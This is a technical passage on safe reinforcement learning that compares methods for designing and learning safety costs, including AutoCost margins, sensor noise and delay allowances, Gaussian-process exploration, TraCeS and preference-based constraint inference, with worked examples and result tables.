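In the suite's main constraint tests, the agent ignored the constraints, so the violation counts show only how demanding each setting is. In a separate test, the agent's reward was a weighted mix of the task reward and the number of constraints satisfied at each step. More weight on the constraints quickly reduced violations, but too much ruined task performance.

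### Searching for a better cost function

A cost that stays at zero until the agent reaches the limit could explain why standard algorithms keep violating constraints even when their budget is zero. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) investigated this in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, using constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. Both algorithms brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when the budget was 0.5 per run, but they continued to violate the constraint when the budget was zero.

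The first experiments used cost budgets below zero, which no policy can meet. CPO stopped optimizing the reward and only reduced the cost. With a budget of −1, it had no violations but performed much worse on the task. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero.

Next, they tried three costs based on the distance d to the nearest obstacle:

| Cost of a step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
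|---|---|---|
| Distance moved towards the obstacle, never negative | no violations, poor reward | almost no violations, good reward |
| 1 for any step that brings the robot no further away | no violations, very poor reward | almost no violations, very poor reward |
| Change in distance, negative when moving away | violations remain | violations remain |

He et al. attribute the third failure to the negative costs. Without discounting, the costs d(s_{t−1}) − d(s_t) add up over a run to the first distance minus the last. A robot can therefore drive straight through a hazard and still have a total cost of zero or less if it ends the run at least as far from an obstacle as it started.

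They then automated the search. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers, which turned eight distance-sensor readings into an extra, non-negative cost. The program started with 50 random candidates, added each one's output to the original cost, and trained both algorithms with the result. It kept the 10% of candidates with the fewest violations, or with the highest reward if enough candidates had no violations, and altered them randomly to produce the next generation. The search took about 54 hours.

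With the best extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations after training in the task used for the search and in three other combinations of task and obstacle, over five random seeds. The extra cost also worked for a simulated car. For a four-legged robot, it worked with PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO failed to learn the task with or without it. The extra cost reduced the reward in the tasks with the simple robot.

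A map of the extra cost shows high values just outside the hazard, so the search had in effect found a margin. A hand-made margin three times the original size also eliminated violations, but with much less reward. Neither algorithm brought the combined cost to zero, so the robot evidently still entered the margin, but no longer the hazard. A plausible explanation is that these algorithms miss a target of zero by a small amount, and the margin keeps that miss from becoming a violation.

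*AutoCost* describes the benchmark's default costs as binary, but according to its appendix only the pillar cost is. The hazard cost is max(0, R − d), where R is the hazard's radius and d is the robot's distance from its centre, so it grows as the robot goes deeper. Violations persisted with both kinds of cost, so the experiments are better evidence for making the cost positive before the robot reaches the limit than for replacing a binary cost with a graded one. The experiments also evaluate only the trained policy. Each generation of the search requires about a hundred training runs, many with violations, so the search should be run in a simulator.

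### Estimating the steps to danger

Mani and colleagues keep the flag but also give the policy an estimate of how many steps remain before the next unsafe state. In their grid-world example, an agent has to reach a goal without entering water. The agent learned to reach the goal when it received its distance to the nearest water. Without that distance, it became so cautious that it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start.

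When the distance to an unsafe state is unavailable, a network can learn a substitute. After each run, the program labels every state with the number of steps before the next unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. The network learns a probability for each number of steps. If half of the past visits to a state led to an unsafe state two steps later and the other half stayed safe, the network should give 50% to two steps and 50% to the horizon. Its predictions, like a safety critic's, reflect past behaviour.

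Adding this estimate to CPO's inputs improved both safety and performance in a task where a robot hand turns a pen. The hand dropped the pen about 4,800 times during training instead of 6,700, and the final return rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a Safety Gym navigation task, the estimate mostly improved performance. The return nearly doubled, from 6.25 to 11.63, but the cost per 100 steps fell only from 1.61 to 1.49.

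### Noise and delay as part of the margin

A numerical reading can also mislead. Suppose a thermometer shows 26.5°C, may read up to 0.4°C too low, and took the measurement a minute ago. If the room can warm by 0.3°C in a minute, it may now be at

$$26.5+0.4+0.3=27.2^\circ\text{C}$$

which is above the limit of 27°C. In general, with reading y, largest error e, fastest rise ρ and age τ, the controller can be sure that the room complies only if

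$$y+e+\rho\tau\le C$$

Here the highest acceptable reading is 26.3°C. The prediction of the next reading should also include the same allowance. In the earlier example with one cooler, the controller needed 3 kW when the temperature was exactly 26.5°C. If the temperature could be as high as 27.2°C, it needs 4.4 kW, so the uncertainty adds 1.4 kW.

A strict bound on the error is often unrealistic. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2°C, an allowance of 0.4°C covers about 97.7% of readings. With 144 readings a day, about three would be too low by more than 0.4°C. Averaging several readings reduces random error but uses older data. Four readings taken a minute apart halve the typical error, but their average age is 1.5 minutes, in which time the room may have warmed by 0.45°C. Averaging also does not correct a thermometer that always reads 0.4°C too low.

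Noise is more harmful when the controller calculates speed from two positions. If each position can be wrong by 0.03 metres and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the speed can be wrong by 0.6 metres per second. A robot approaching a wall at 1 metre per second may appear to be moving at 0.4. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it would seem to need 0.04 metres to stop instead of 0.25.

When the signal is delayed, the controller can recover part of the missing information because it knows which actions it has chosen since the measurement. If the last reading was 26.0°C and the cooler has run at 3 kW for one step since then, the model predicts that the room is now at 26.5°C. The margin then has to cover only the error in that prediction. For a learned policy, the designer can add the recent actions to the state. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite Hester and Stone (2013), who used this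 approach for a robot vehicle whose brakes responded slowly.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed observations by up to 20 steps for two learning algorithms, and performance fell as the delay grew. Delaying actions had a similar effect. Delaying only the reward had a much smaller effect, because the learner could still connect the reward to the action that produced it. The exception was a humanoid robot, for which delaying the reward mattered more.

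### Sensors that stick or drop out

The suite also simulates two common faults. A stuck sensor repeats its last value, and a dropped sensor returns zero. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested fault probabilities up to 70% and fault lengths up to 50 steps. Both faults substantially reduced final performance, although mild sticking did less harm than mild dropouts.

Whether zero is a safe default depends on the quantity. If a failed thermometer returns 0°C, the room appears to be 27 degrees below its limit, and the controller may switch the cooling off. The controller will probably stop a robot whose failed distance sensor returns 0 metres, because the robot appears to be touching the wall. A designer should choose a default that the controller treats as unsafe, or keep the last reading and widen the margin as it ages. With the figures above, a last reading of 24°C is usable for about 8 minutes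 and 40 seconds, while 24 + 0.4 + 0.3τ is at most 27. After that, a backup controller should take over.

A stuck sensor is harder to detect because it keeps sending values that look new. Real readings usually fluctuate a little, so a long series of identical values is suspicious. The operator can also compare the sensor with its neighbours, or check whether it responds to a deliberate change in cooling.

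Small faults can be serious when they occur together. The easiest combined setting in the suite delays observations and actions by three steps, gives sensors a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step, and adds mild noise and some other disturbances. In this setting, one algorithm's average return fell from 983 to 514 for a two-legged walker and from 934 to 103 for the humanoid. The fault, delay and combined tests all measured task performance, not safety violations, so they don't show how often a safety signal would exceed its limit.

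### Mapping an unknown signal from noisy readings

Sometimes a sensor can measure the signal only in the system's current state. For example, a robot that must avoid ground steeper than 25° may be able to measure the slope only where it stands, so it has to estimate the slope at places it has not visited.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model for this purpose. It gives every position a mean and a standard deviation, and assumes that nearby positions have similar values. A common choice for the similarity of positions x and x′ is

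$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

where σ_f is the uncertainty before any reading and ℓ is the distance over which values stay similar. After one reading y₁ at position x₁, with noise of standard deviation σ_n, the estimates elsewhere are

$$\mu(x)=m+\frac{k(x,x_1)}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2}(y_1-m),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\sigma_f^2-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where m is the mean expected beforehand. The robot may enter a position only if μ + 2σ is within the limit. Suppose m is 15°, σ_f is 6°, ℓ is 2 metres and σ_n is 1°, and the robot measures 12° where it stands:

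| Distance from the reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations | May enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 12.1° | 1.0° | 14.1° | yes |
| 1 m | 12.4° | 3.0° | 18.3° | yes |
| 2 m | 13.2° | 4.8° | 22.8° | yes |
| 3 m | 14.1° | 5.7° | 25.4° | no |

The robot can drive 2 metres, take another reading there, and use both readings to decide how much further it may go. Measuring again at the starting point would hardly help, because even with a perfect reading of 12° there, the bound at 3 metres would still be about 25.4°. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) and Wachi and colleagues (2018) used Gaussian processes for this kind of exploration, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe as predicting the safety of neighbouring states.

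The method needs a safe starting point, and its bounds are only as reliable as its assumptions. If the ground drops away sharply within a metre, a model with ℓ = 2 metres will be far too confident. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about a method that models the unknown part of a machine's dynamics with a Gaussian process. They say its safety guarantee depends heavily on the model's confidence intervals being correct.

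### Learning a signal from labels on whole runs

In some tasks, people can recognize an unsafe run but can't define a signal or a limit. Low and Kumar's method, TraCeS, receives only a safe or unsafe label for a run or part of one. It learns a score between 0 and 1 for each step and multiplies the scores to estimate the probability that the run is safe so far.

Suppose this probability is 0.98 after the first step, 0.98 after the second, 0.49 after the third and 0.49 after the fourth. The scores are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the third step accounts for most of the drop. Scores can't exceed 1, so a later action can never make an unsafe run safe. Taking logarithms turns the product of the scores into a sum, so PPO-Lagrangian can treat each step's log-score as a cost. Low and Kumar required the expected discounted sum of the log-scores to be at least log 0.9.

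Discounting gives late violations little weight here, as it does in a safety critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step at time 500 that cuts the probability of safety from 1 to 0.01 adds only −0.03 to the discounted sum, well within the allowance of −0.105.

Low and Kumar first trained the scoring network on existing data and kept updating it as the policy changed. A script that knew the true costs supplied the labels, marking a run unsafe when it had more than 25 unsafe steps. They compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs and the budget, and with a simpler model that learned a cost for each step and a budget separately. The table gives average return and number of unsafe steps for four of the twelve tasks, over eight training seeds:

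| Task | True cost known | Separate cost and budget | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 46.6 / 21.5 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS stayed within the budget on average in all twelve tasks, a good result for a method that never receives a cost or a limit. But on Walker2d its average cost was 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9 across seeds, so some of the policies probably exceeded the budget of 25. In the simpler model, the labels can't determine the total cost or the budget, because adding 10 to both leaves every label unchanged.

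The learned scores also don't measure the same thing as a safety signal. The estimated cost was usually highest within five steps after the run had used up its budget, with smaller peaks after other unsafe steps. The same state can therefore get a mild score early in a run and a severe one later. If the labels instead meant "no reading ever exceeded 27°C", the score would drop at the first violation, and later violations would barely change it because the run would already count as unsafe. Either way, the score helps to train a policy, but a controller couldn't compare it with a fixed limit at each step.

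TraCeS also used many labels. In the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs per task. At 30 seconds per run, a person would take about 33 hours to label 4,000 runs, and would make mistakes that the labelling script didn't.

### Learning a constraint from comparisons

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add comparisons to the labels. For each pair of runs, the feedback shows which one is safer. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run τ an estimated cost Ĉ and predicts

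$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}}$$

A safety label works as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose estimated cost is set at zero.

Comparisons rank the runs but give little information about how far apart their costs are. This matters because the constraint applies to the average cost. Suppose the budget is 20, nine runs cost 10 each, and one costs 130. The average is 22, which is over budget. A model that estimates the cost of the bad run at 30 ranks and labels all ten correctly, but its estimated average is 12, so the policy appears safe. Li and colleagues argue that such extreme runs are typical, because one collision often leads to more.

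One remedy is to train the model to place unsafe runs above the limit by a margin δ, instead of just above it. This raises the estimates for unsafe runs and therefore the average estimate. During policy training, the program adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in new labels.

They compared the method with the standard model and with RLSF, a 2024 method by Chirra and colleagues that learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step. In three navigation tasks, the average return and true cost over five seeds were:

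| Task (budget) | True cost known | Li and colleagues | Standard comparisons | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

In all three tasks, the standard model underestimated the cost and its policies exceeded the budget. RLSF's policies were so cautious that they achieved little. The new method stayed within the budget on average, but individual policies may have exceeded it in the Button task, where the spread across seeds was 5.65. The choice of δ also matters, since the model was too lenient with no gap and too strict with a gap of 2.

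A learned constraint can also become outdated as the policy changes. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on old data, the average cost in the Goal task was 22.7, above the limit of 20. With new labels during training, it was 18.5. The method assumes that the feedback contains no errors or contradictions, but people are likely to introduce some when they compare runs that are nearly equally safe.
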